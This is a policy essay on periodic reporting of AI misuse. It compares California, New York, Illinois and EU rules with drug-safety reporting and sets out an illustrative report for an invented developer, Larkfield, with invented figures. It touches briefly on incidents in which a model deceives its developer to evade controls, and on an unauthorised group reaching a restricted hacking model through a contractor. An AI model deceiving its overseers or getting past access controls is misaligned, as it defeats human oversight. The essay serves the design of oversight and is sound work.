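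It makes sense to ask about internal use because developers often use a model themselves well before they release it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues to writing such summaries, reports that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A report that arrived with the public release would be too late to warn anyone about those six weeks. The summary could also cover misuse by employees who abuse their access. But the summary, which is the most frequent report in any of these laws, doesn't cover misuse by customers, the group that includes nearly all potential misusers.

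The Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first due date as 1 January 2027. The report may be very short, because under the laws' shared template an incident generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. A report of no incidents would be ambiguous, because developers don't have to file anything when they find none.

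### New York's schedule and Illinois's audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As in California, large developers must review their frameworks every year and summarise the risks of internal use every three months. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must agree to any different schedule for the summaries. This difference from California is small but useful, because a company that could set its own schedule might choose one that skipped a quarter it didn't want to report on.

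From 2028, the office will report every year to the governor and leading legislators. Each report will contain anonymised and combined information on the incidents the office has reviewed, other information relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes to the law that the office recommends. The office must not publish any company's secrets.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current one. The law's strictest condition therefore applies to a document that covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts and contains nothing about risk. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

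New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to send a required document, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework. Penalizing companies for not following their own frameworks makes their published promises enforceable, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. The law does not let the attorney general order a developer to add a safeguard or stop offering a model.

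Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. The penalties are the same as in New York, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

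An audit would catch a developer that failed to test a filter every month as promised, but it might not catch one that ran the monthly tests using a method that missed most attacks. Similarly, the FDA had found no violations in the long-acting opioid programme by September 2019, although the companies had missed every training target. Compliance audits are useful, but they can't replace evidence on whether misuse has fallen.

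### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closest to the drug system in linking a reported risk to a required measure. It applies mainly to online platforms and search engines, with the strictest duties for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service in this group. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

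The provider of such a service must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and also before it introduces a function likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 34, in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Digital Services Act* (2022), covers risks from the service's design and from how people use it, so it includes misuse. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to children, elections, public security and fundamental rights, and a harm can count even if it kills fewer than 50 people.

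For each risk it finds, the provider must introduce reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that the provider must also consider how these measures affect fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. This requirement resembles the limit on the burden of a REMS, since a chatbot that refused every question about medicines or elections would harm people with good reasons to ask.

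An independent auditor then checks the provider's compliance every year. The provider publishes the risk assessment, the audit report and an account of how it has responded to the audit, according to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*. Researchers vetted by regulators can also request data to study the risks and whether the measures are adequate. Under the AI Act's Code, by contrast, outside evaluators can test the model but have no right to data on its use. If a provider breaks the rules, the Commission can order it to comply and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

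It is less clear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, says the designation applies only to the part that retrieves information, not to the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are less certain. The designation is based on the 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, who are only some of ChatGPT's users there. But OpenAI also has to assess risks from "related systems", and they think there is a case for including the chat function.

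Someone can use ChatGPT to write a phishing email without a web search, so OpenAI can leave this misuse out of its assessment if the assessment doesn't have to cover the chat function. If it does, OpenAI will have to assess the risk each year, respond to it and let an auditor check the response.

A chatbot can also come under the law as part of a larger service. Grok, for example, is part of the social network X, which already has these duties. In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The August designation did not include Claude or the Gemini chatbot.

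Outsiders have not yet learned much from the yearly reports about which measures work. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, must publish, with the Commission, a yearly comparison of the main risks and best practices. The first appeared in November 2025. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises that first comparison for mostly summarising public information and not assessing whether companies had complied or whether their measures were effective. PRAC also reads reports from many companies together, but it has to decide whether the evidence justifies a change.

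### The duties compared

| Document | Interval | Contents | Misuse data required? | Who reads it | What the reader can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions; also after major changes | Test results, safeguards and the argument that risks are acceptable | Description of use, but no counts | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Stronger safeguards, restriction or withdrawal of the model; fines |
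| Safety framework (California, New York, Illinois) | Yearly review | How the company manages catastrophic risks | No | Anyone | No changes to safeguards; attorney general can seek fines |
| Internal-use summary (California, New York) | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | Catastrophic risks from the company's own use | No | State office, in confidence | No changes to safeguards; attorney general can seek fines |
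| State's own report (California from 2027, New York from 2028) | Yearly | Critical safety incidents the state has reviewed | Only if misuse caused such an incident | Legislators; in New York also the governor | Legislators can change the law |
| Illinois audit | Yearly from 2028 | Whether the company complies | No set counts | Auditor examines the company; attorney general enforces the law | No changes to safeguards; attorney general can seek fines |
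| Digital Services Act risk assessment and audit | Yearly; assessment also before critical new functions | Systemic risks, measures against them and compliance | Assessment of risks from use, but no set counts | Commission, national regulator, auditor and public | Compliance with the law; fines |

Two of these regulators could ask for misuse figures without a new law. The AI Office can request information from any company with a model in the EU's top group, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* notes that it can fine a company just for refusing. The office could ask each company for the number of accounts banned for attempted cyberattacks, the number of users and the date of each case. It would have to repeat the request with the same definitions to see whether the figures were changing.

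New York's office could make the request permanent. The RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. Any new rule has to fit the law's purpose, which is mainly to prevent catastrophes, so the office could more easily justify requiring regular counts of attempts to make biological weapons than counts of romance scams.

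## What a periodic AI misuse report would contain

A regulator who reads today's threat reports and Model Reports cannot tell whether misuse is rising or whether a safeguard has reduced it. A periodic report modelled on drug safety reports and risk management plans could help answer both questions. No developer publishes such a report yet, so the example here uses an invented developer, Larkfield, and invented figures. Each requirement taken from a drug guideline or an earlier AI proposal is listed with its source. The rest are new, untested suggestions.

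A periodic AI misuse report could draw on *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which sorts safety information into development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. The paper also lists what a developer might disclose. For cybersecurity, this includes incidents in which a model found a new software flaw or someone used it to break into a network. For biology, it includes records of who used dangerous capabilities and who broke the usage policy. The paper leaves open when and how often developers should report.

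*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends a report every three months and an update within 14 days if something undermines the argument that a model is safe. It also recommends that companies present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and explain why they left out any recommended evidence, because readers can't otherwise distinguish a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. The guide covers only a developer's internal use of its models, but these rules would work equally well for misuse by customers.

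Larkfield's report has seven sections:

| Section | Contents | Drug counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Models and access routes | Every model in use and each way of reaching it | Approval status |
| Exposure | How much people used each model | Patient exposure |
| Patterns of misuse | Cases by category, with estimates of how many the company missed | Patterns of use and summary tables of cases |
| Signal table | Every investigation that was open or closed during the period | Signal table |
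| Signal evaluation | Evidence and reasoning for each closed signal | Signal evaluation |
| Measures | Tests of each safeguard and its burden on honest users | Effectiveness of risk minimisation |
| Actions | Proposed changes, with dates | Conclusions and actions |

### Models, access routes and exposure

The report covers the first half of 2027 and opens with the models that people could use in that period:

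| Model and access route | Customers | Sessions (millions) | Sessions with no stored logs (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, Larkfield's own app | 20 million people | 600 | 0 |
| Current model, other companies' software and cloud platforms | 40,000 businesses | 300 | 80 |
| Previous model, all routes | 3 million people and businesses | 99 | 20 |
| Current model with fewer safeguards, approved security teams only | 150 organisations | 1 | 0 |
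| Total | | 1,000 | 100 |

Larkfield writes one report for all its models because a user who fails to misuse one can try another. The EMA similarly expects a single report to cover every approved use, form and dose of an active substance, with separate figures where helpful.

A session here is one conversation or one run of an AI agent. Sessions are an imperfect unit because a conversation may last a minute and an agent may work all night. Customer counts are also imperfect, since one person can open ten accounts and one business account can serve thousands of people. Larkfield therefore also reports the total volume of computation, one of the figures that Stein and colleagues list for governments to request. Their list also includes use by sector, by region and by access to tools such as a web browser. The figures on tools are probably the most useful for studying misuse, because an agent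 that can run code can carry out an attack that a chatbot can only describe. Stein and colleagues warn that competitors could use sector and regional figures to find gaps in the market, so Larkfield sends those only to the regulator.

The last column of the table shows how much use the company cannot review afterwards. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of the models that get extra safeguards, explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days by default. It temporarily lets some eligible business customers use the general-access models without any storage, and is introducing a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. A tenth of Larkfield's sessions leave no logs, and the report lists them as missing information, as a drug company would.

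Larkfield also needs data from the platforms that resell its models. When drug companies share a product, EMA wants a written agreement on who prepares and submits the report, and Larkfield's contracts with cloud companies would need a similar clause.

### Why the number of detected cases can mislead

The number of cases a developer detects depends on three quantities:

detected cases = uses × misuse rate × detection rate

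In the second half of 2026, Larkfield's customers had a billion sessions. Suppose that 10 in every million were attempted cyberattacks, or 10,000 in all, and that Larkfield's filter caught 45% of them. It would have detected 4,500. If the figure for the next half-year is 9,000, there are at least three possible explanations:

| | Uses | Misuse rate | Detection rate | Detected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
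| Second half of 2026 | 1 billion | 10 per million | 45% | 4,500 |
| Better filter | 1 billion | 10 per million | 90% | 9,000 |
| More misuse | 1 billion | 20 per million | 45% | 9,000 |
| More use | 2 billion | 10 per million | 45% | 9,000 |

The exposure figures show that use did not grow, which rules out the last explanation. Readers need to know how the detection rate changed to choose between the other two. If a company publishes only the count, misuse may appear to rise when the company improves its filter, and will appear to have been solved if it stops looking.

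Larkfield replaced its filter on 1 January 2027 and kept the old one running through January without letting it block anything. On the same traffic, the old filter caught 750 attack sessions and the new one caught 1,500. The better filter therefore explains the whole increase, and there is no sign that attacks became more common. Drug companies make a similar comparison when they change how they estimate exposure.

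### What a random audit can show

Comparing two filters cannot reveal the attacks that both miss. Larkfield can estimate how many there are by reviewing a random sample of sessions, whether or not the filter flagged them.

This works well for common misuse. Suppose reviewers read 20,000 sessions and find 10 in which someone was preparing a scam. The rate is 0.05%, or about 500,000 of the billion sessions. With only 10 cases, the true number could easily be anywhere from 240,000 to 920,000. If the filter caught 100,000 scam sessions in the same period, it caught about 20% of them, or between 11% and 42% given that range. This estimate is rough but much more useful than the count of 100,000 alone.

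The same audit would be nearly useless for cyberattacks. At 10 per million, a sample of 20,000 sessions contains 0.2 attacks on average, so reviewers would find none in about 82% of such audits. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cases in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so an auditor who finds no cases can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For 20,000 sessions, the limit is 0.015%, or 150,000 attack sessions in a billion, which is 15 times the real number in this example. To show that a kind of misuse happens less than once in a million sessions, reviewers would have to read about 3 million sessions without finding a case.

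AI reviewers could read that many, but they would also miss some cases. If they recognise only 60% of attacks, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*. Larkfield therefore mixes known attacks into the sample and reports how many the reviewers recognised.

The company needs other evidence for rare misuse. Outside testers can open ordinary accounts and attempt attacks without telling the monitoring team. If they make 400 attempts and the filter catches 360, the detection rate is 90%, though real criminals may use tricks that the testers have not thought of. Delaney and colleagues propose a similar measurement for the AI monitors that watch a developer's internal models, along with the rate of false alarms.

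Larkfield can also look at cases that victims, police or security companies reported to it. Suppose there were 40 of these and its filter had already caught 22, or 55%. This figure is probably too low, because victims are less likely to report attacks that the filter stopped early. The testers' figure may be too high. Dividing the 9,000 detected sessions by the testers' rate gives an estimate of 10,000 attack sessions, and dividing by 55% gives about 16,000. The report should include both estimates.

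The storage period also affects the audit. If the company deletes most logs after 30 days, it cannot wait until the end of June to sample January's logs. It has to draw a sample every month. It should sample whole accounts as well as single sessions, because some misuse is visible only across many requests.

### Shared categories for misuse

Regulators can compare companies only if the companies count the same things. EMA requires drug companies to state which version of the medical dictionary they used to classify reactions. AI developers would need a shared dictionary of misuse and a rule for what counts as one case. Larkfield counts everything one person or group does as a single case, however many accounts they use. Otherwise, one spammer's 5,000 automatically registered accounts would outweigh every other form of misuse in the table.

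The threshold for a misuse case could be as low as the one for a drug case report. A case could require only an account or group of linked accounts, a model, a suspected prohibited purpose, and stored evidence that someone else can check.

Larkfield then records how far each case went, as far as it knows:

| Category | Cases | Model refused | Model helped | Someone used the result | Confirmed harm |
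|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 140 | 60 | 50 | 22 | 8 |
| Fraud | 900 | 200 | 450 | 190 | 60 |
| Biological weapons | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each case appears only in the column for the furthest stage it reached. If Larkfield later learns that a user the model refused went ahead by other means, it corrects the record in the next report and notes that its model did not help. The table makes it harder to present refusals as harm prevented. It also shows that the one biological case in which the model helped deserves more attention than most of the 900 frauds.

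### Signals and their evaluation

The signal table has the same columns as the drug version, plus columns for the access route and the date of the earliest known misuse. It also lists suspicions that turned out to be wrong.

| | Stolen access keys | Surge in requests for attack code | Questions about a toxin, split across accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access route | Business software | Larkfield's app | Larkfield's app |
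| Earliest known misuse | December 2026 | None | April 2027 |
| Date detected | February 2027 | March 2027 | May 2027 |
| Status on 30 June | Closed, confirmed | Closed, refuted | Open, decision expected in September |
| Source | Customer's complaint about a bill | Automated filter | Tip from a researcher |
| Key data | 14 stolen keys, three break-ins | 310 of 320 accounts belonged to students on one security course | 11 accounts asked for parts of one procedure |
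| Method of evaluation | Search for keys in use on unrelated networks | Review of the accounts; university confirmed the course | Comparison of payments and timing; review by an outside biologist |
| Action | Victims told; limits on unusual use | Filter adjusted | Accounts suspended |

EMA treats important new information about a closed signal as a new signal, so Larkfield would have to reopen the refuted signal if one of the students later attacked a real company.

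In its evaluation of each closed signal, the company explains what it searched for, what it found and why it reached its conclusion. For the stolen-key signal, Larkfield looked for keys used from two unrelated networks within the same hour. It found 60, of which 46 belonged to customers whose staff worked from several places and 14 had been stolen. The stolen keys were blocked a median of 19 days after a thief first used them.

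The strongest counterargument is that this search would miss a thief who sends traffic through the customer's own network. To test this, Larkfield asked 300 randomly chosen business customers to check their bills for use they could not explain, and none found any. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 1% of the 40,000 customers, or 400, could still have had a stolen key. Larkfield has therefore shown that the risk is real, but not how common it is.

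### Measures and their cost to honest users

Larkfield's new filter catches 90% of attack sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. Because almost all of the billion sessions are innocent, the filter flags about a million innocent sessions along with 9,000 attacks, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. A developer that reported all these flags as stopped cyberattacks would mostly be counting sessions by students, programmers and security staff. Anthropic similarly tells its users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation of its usage policy.

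Larkfield's reviewers don't have time to read all one million flagged sessions, so they check a random sample of 5,000 and find 45 attacks. From this they estimate that the flagged sessions contain about 9,000 attacks, with a plausible range of 6,600 to 12,000.

Suppose a stricter filter would catch 95% of attacks but wrongly flag 0.5% of innocent sessions. It would stop 500 more attack sessions and interrupt 4 million more innocent ones, or 8,000 for each extra attack stopped. This might be worthwhile for biological weapons but clearly not for scam emails. The calculation serves the same purpose as the benefit section in a drug report. Readers can check it only if the company reports false alarms, the kind of burden that the clozapine reports left out.

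Larkfield also reports whether bans last. It searches for each banned group again after 90 days and finds that 30 of the 140 groups behind its cyberattack cases have returned with new accounts. The real number is probably higher, because groups that hide well are hard to recognise.

### A standing plan with steps agreed in advance

Larkfield ends the report by proposing actions, each with a date and a person responsible. Changes to safeguards go into a standing plan, its counterpart to the drug risk management plan. For each concern, the plan includes a way to monitor it and a measure to reduce it. The plan also includes a numerical limit and a decision on what happens if the company misses it, both of which the fentanyl programme lacked.

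| Concern | Monitoring | Measure | Indicator | Step if the indicator fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks (identified risk) | 400 unannounced test attacks a month | Filter | Catches at least 85% | New accounts lose the ability to run code until the filter passes a new test |
| Help with biological weapons (potential risk) | Quarterly tests by outside biologists | Filter and human review | No tester obtains a complete procedure | Only verified researchers can use the model for the affected topics |
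| Stolen access keys (identified risk) | Search for unusual use | Automatic block | Median of three days or less from first misuse to block | Spending limit on every key |
| Outsiders reaching the restricted model (potential risk) | Weekly check of users against the approved list | Vetting and individual logins | No unapproved user | Larkfield closes the route and replaces all logins |
| Sessions with no stored logs (missing information) | Count of such sessions | Monitoring inside the customer's own cloud | Covers 90% of these sessions by December | No new exemptions from storage |

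The steps draw on *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which lists the ways a developer can restrict a model after release. The developer can block some users, limit how often people use the model, remove a capability, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. O'Brien and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will trigger a restriction, and making the trigger automatic where a failure could spread quickly. In one of their invented cases, a company limits the number of prompts per hour after criminals misuse its model, but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. Customers need to know about possible restrictions before they build a service on the model, so O'Brien and colleagues want the contract to include them. They add that a developer can't enforce most of these restrictions once people can download the model.

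The indicators need enough data behind them, because people will soon ignore an indicator that keeps failing by chance. Suppose a filter catches 90% of attacks in the long run and the minimum allowed is 85%. With 100 test attacks a month, the filter would fall below the minimum by chance in about 4% of months, and the chance of at least one false failure in a year would be 39%. With 400 test attacks a month, that yearly chance is below 1%.

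The regulator approves the plan before the period begins, and Larkfield cannot drop an indicator in the same report that shows a failing result for it. To replace an indicator, Larkfield has to report both the old and the new one for one period. This rule would have exposed the fentanyl surveys' switch from measuring what doctors did to measuring what they knew.

### How often to report

AI models change much faster than drugs. Anthropic designated new models for extra safeguards on 9 June, 31 August and 9 November 2026, 83 and 70 days apart. A drug company has 70 days after its data lock point to write a report. On that schedule, some data in a six-monthly report would be more than eight months old when the report arrived, and the developer might have released three new models since the oldest data was recorded.

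If developers had to file a report with every new model, the periods would vary in length, which would make the counts hard to compare, and the developer could choose when each period ended. People also continue to use older models. All six that Anthropic had designated by November, including the two from June, were still on its list of current models.

A fixed calendar is therefore better, with figures broken down by model. Larkfield sends its tables every three months, within 30 days of the end of the quarter, and the full report, with the evaluations, every six months. A quarter is too short to judge trends in rare misuse, because a category that averages ten cases a quarter will often vary between about 4 and 17 by chance. Google's threat report for the last quarter of 2025 appeared 43 days after the quarter ended, so 45 days is a realistic limit for the full report. A report with a data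 lock point of 30 June is then due on 14 August.

The regulator also has 45 days to reply, so Larkfield hears back by 28 September. It then has three months to correct any problem before the next data lock point. Companies in the American programme for long-acting opioids once had only five weeks.

If Larkfield releases a model on 1 June, the report covers only 30 days of its use. The exposure table shows this so that readers don't mistake a lack of cases for evidence of safety. Larkfield follows Delaney and colleagues' 14-day rule for new models and broken safeguards, which can't wait for the next periodic report. Their guide also lets companies keep routine reports short and refer to recent tests that are still valid, so readers don't have to read the same results twice.

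All developers should have the same data lock points. Attackers use several companies' models, so if fraud fell at one company and rose at another in the same quarter, the regulator would have reason to suspect that the attackers had switched models.

### Restricted access to models that can hack

The closest AI equivalent to the strictest REMS measures is the restricted release of models that are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group for defensive security work. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries were to join in June, once they met Anthropic's security requirements.

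Vetted security teams and life scientists can now apply for the latest version, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. The security scheme has had three levels of access since October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The elements to assure safe use have these rough counterparts:

| REMS element | Drug example | Counterpart for Mythos models |
|---|---|---|
| Certified prescribers | Doctor takes a course and enrols | Anthropic vets the organisation |
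| Certified pharmacies | Pharmacist checks for an authorisation | Limits on access through other companies' platforms |
| Restricted settings | Only hospitals give the drug | Security requirements for the early partners |
| Evidence of safe use | Pregnancy test before each prescription | No close counterpart |
| Monitoring | Regular eye tests | Storage of prompts and answers for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring |
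| Registry | Company follows each patient | Record of approved organisations |

The lack of a check on each task matters because an approved organisation can use the model for many different tasks. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full after approval, but it works more like a drug label than like a pharmacist who refuses to dispense without a test result. Checking every task would be slow and would probably add little for a team that scans its own code all day. Checks make more sense for the riskiest tasks, such as attacking a live system, where the model could require evidence that the system's owner has agreed.

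Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview continuously since its release, despite Anthropic's restrictions. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess the model's location. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

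Vetting customers doesn't stop someone who gets in through a supplier, so Larkfield's plan has an indicator for unapproved users of any kind. The report also gives the number of employees and contractors who can use versions with fewer safeguards, a figure that Delaney and colleagues recommend giving to regulators. Leaked access is worse than the theft of some tablets because many people can use it at once, but a developer that still controls the model can shut it off within minutes, while a drug company can't recall a tablet that someone has already swallowed.

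The restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is also less separate from the generally available one, Fable 5.2, than a restricted drug is from other drugs. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so anyone who defeats Fable's safeguards gets much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. A report on Mythos alone would miss this misuse through Fable, which is another reason to cover all versions together.

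Restricting access also has drawbacks. By early June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. The 200 organisations in the programme were at most about 0.1% of that number. To judge whether the restriction is proportionate, as the law requires for a REMS, a regulator would need to know how many organisations applied, how many the developer refused and how long they waited. It should also ask how many flaws the partners had fixed, because finding a flaw protects nobody until it is fixed, and Anthropic describes checking and fixing flaws as the bottleneck.

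Developers should also report why they relax a restriction. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for the general release of such capabilities. It released Fable 5 a week later. The safeguards may have been ready by then, but a regulator should see the test results behind the decision.

The US government used export controls to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their release, and later lifted the controls. A standing plan would set out beforehand which failure leads to a suspension and which test the developer must pass to end it.

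### Who reads the report, and who checks it

Parts of the report would help attackers or competitors. Kolt and colleagues would address this by giving governments all the information, but giving other developers and independent experts only the information on harms and safeguards. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any, which gives them a reason to take part.

Their design places usage statistics among the information for governments only. Other developers would then see cases of misuse without the exposure figures, and could not calculate rates. Larkfield therefore rounds its exposure figures and shares them more widely:

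| Information | Regulator | Other developers and experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Full breakdown | Rounded totals for each model | Rounded total |
| Misuse cases and detection rates | Everything | Everything, without the company's name | Totals by category |
| Signals | Everything | Methods and warning signs | Short descriptions |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Confidential annex | Those that other models probably share | After repair |
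| Staff access and vetting | Confidential annex | Nothing | Nothing |

Leaving out the company's name protects the company from embarrassment, but Kolt and colleagues admit that readers may sometimes guess which company it is. Readers probably often will, because there are so few frontier developers. Kolt and colleagues also suggest protecting companies from legal liability for what they report. The protection should cover the disclosure but not the harm itself, or a negligent developer could escape a lawsuit by reporting its own negligence.

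The audit intrudes on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong, because reviewers read their conversations. Stein and colleagues recommend letting as few employees as possible see personal data, and removing or hiding it wherever possible. Larkfield's software removes names and addresses before anyone reads a session, and records who opened it. The regulator receives counts, and before publishing them it combines any small enough to identify someone. If the regulator doubts a classification, its inspectors can read the session at Larkfield's offices without taking a copy. Larkfield cannot avoid the intrusion by auditing only volunteers, because criminals are unlikely to volunteer.

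An outside auditor has to control the steps that the company could manipulate. The auditor draws the random sample, runs the unannounced test attacks and rechecks some of the sessions to see whether Larkfield's staff classified them correctly. Stein and colleagues warn that monitoring can be poor when the industry pays for it, so the regulator should choose the auditor and collect the fee from the company. Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators approve auditors and penalise deliberate or negligent misreporting. They also warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may lead some developers to test less, so the law would have to set the minimum size of the audit and the number of test attacks.

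The regulator also needs evidence that does not come from the developer. In the fentanyl programme, insurance claims revealed what the companies' surveys had missed. For AI misuse, the nearest equivalent is the cases that police, banks and security companies find on their own. Each year, the regulator could take a random sample of these cases, ask every developer whether its models were involved, and compare the answers with the developers' earlier reports.

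## Where the drug model does not fit AI

AI models differ from drugs in ways that make a periodic misuse report harder to write, check and act on. Careful report design can solve most of the problems caused by models that keep changing, companies that avoid looking for misuse, and published details that help attackers. It can only partly make up for the lack of an agreed measure of benefit and the difficulty of tracking attackers who switch companies. Design alone can't give a regulator power over developers or show what people do with a model they have downloaded.

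### A model changes while people use it

A medicine's active substance usually stays the same for decades, so a company can add this year's cases of liver failure to last year's. AI developers change their models, filters and tools every few months, and customers move from one version to the next at different speeds. Suppose a developer has these figures for two quarters:

| | Old model | New model | Both models |
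|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter: sessions | 800 million | 200 million | 1 billion |
| First quarter: attacks per million sessions | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| Second quarter: sessions | 200 million | 800 million | 1 billion |
| Second quarter: attacks per million sessions | 4 | 16 | 13.6 |

The rate fell by 20% on each model but rose by 70% overall, because use shifted to the model with the higher rate. A regulator needs the overall rate to judge the total harm and the separate rates to judge the safeguards on each model.

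Separate rates for each version are less useful when misuse is rare. If a developer finds 12 attempts to get help with a biological weapon in six months, spread across six versions, each version averages two cases, which is too few to compare. The developer can partly make up for this by running the same set of test attacks on every version and keeping a dated log of changes to models and filters. With these additions, a regulator could follow a changing model reasonably well.

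Changes that other companies make to a model are harder to track. A draft statute by the AI policy writer Dean Ball treats anyone who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on their own data) as the developer of the resulting model. This gives the developer's duties to whoever knows what changed, but an online shop that fine-tunes a model on its product catalogue couldn't run a misuse audit.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes a practical approach from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in which each company in the AI supply chain has duties suited to its stage and discloses the risks it could not evaluate. A company that modifies a model could tell the original developer what it changed, and the developer could test the result. This works well if the modified model still runs on the original developer's servers, where the developer can see how people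 use it.

### No approved uses and no agreed benefit

In its periodic report, a drug company weighs benefits against risks separately for each approved use. A general-purpose model has no approved uses. Risk management standards ask organisations to state what a system is for, but Ziosi and colleagues note that the risks of frontier models also come from unintended uses. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because a model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

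A misuse report does not need a list of approved uses, because a developer only has to define what is prohibited. However, developers can change their own usage policies, whereas a drug company needs the regulator's agreement to change a label. A developer could therefore reduce its misuse figures by permitting something it used to ban. To prevent this, the regulator should set the categories of misuse, and developers should report on all of them, whatever their own policies allow.

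The lack of an agreed benefit is more serious. Drug regulators can test whether a medicine works against an agreed endpoint, such as survival after five years. The AI Now Institute points out that companies selling general-purpose AI are much less likely to make specific, testable claims. The people who benefit from AI are also usually not the people harmed. A patient can accept the risk of a rash in return for pain relief, but a fraud victim gains nothing from the time AI saves a programmer.

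One reply is that regulators rarely need to know a model's total benefit, because most of their decisions concern a single safeguard. For those decisions, it is enough to compare the attacks the safeguard stops with the innocent sessions it interrupts, as Larkfield does. The AI Now Institute, by contrast, argues that regulators can't tell whether a system's benefits outweigh its harms without evidence of specific benefits, and that profit and growth should not be the main measures of benefit.

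Such evidence is realistic to collect for individual applications. Gailmard and colleagues cite legal research tools that often made things up, even though their sellers called them "hallucination-free". Anyone with a set of real legal questions can test that claim. But there is no similar test of whether a model that writes code, translates letters and tutors children does more good than harm.

A misuse report should therefore leave out the overall judgement that ends a drug report. The report would still help a regulator choose between safeguards, but a regulator considering withdrawing a whole model would need other evidence of what the public would lose. The AI Now Institute suggests that for base models, financial regulation and its treatment of systemic risk may be a better guide than the FDA.

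### A developer that looks harder looks worse

A developer that looks harder for misuse finds more cases, so a careful developer that publishes its count may lose customers to a careless one.

Drug companies also have reasons not to look too closely for problems, as the fentanyl programme showed. But doctors and patients can report drug reactions directly to the regulator, which may then learn of a problem the company has ignored. Few people outside an AI company can see that someone has misused its model.

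Gailmard and colleagues argue that a reporting system works only if reporting is in the reporter's interest. The American aviation safety reporting system, one of those they compare, protects people who report from some penalties, including suspension of a pilot's certificate, and releases only anonymised reports. Such protection would help AI developers less, because developers also have to worry about bad publicity and lost sales.

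A rough calculation shows how large penalties would need to be. A company that cares only about money gains by hiding cases if

business lost by reporting > chance of being caught × penalty

If reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in business and an auditor has a 20% chance of finding the omission, the penalty has to exceed $50 million to deter the company from leaving it out. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation would be too low even if the auditor always found the omission. The EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, $600 million, would be enough even if the chance were only 2%. The calculation leaves out the damage to a company's reputation when it is caught, so the necessary penalty may be lower.

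Penalties for hiding cases don't help if the company never finds those cases, so the law also has to require a minimum amount of auditing. Some American proposals begin to address this. Under the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill published by Representative Trahan's office, licensed independent organisations would assess whether the largest developers monitor risks adequately.

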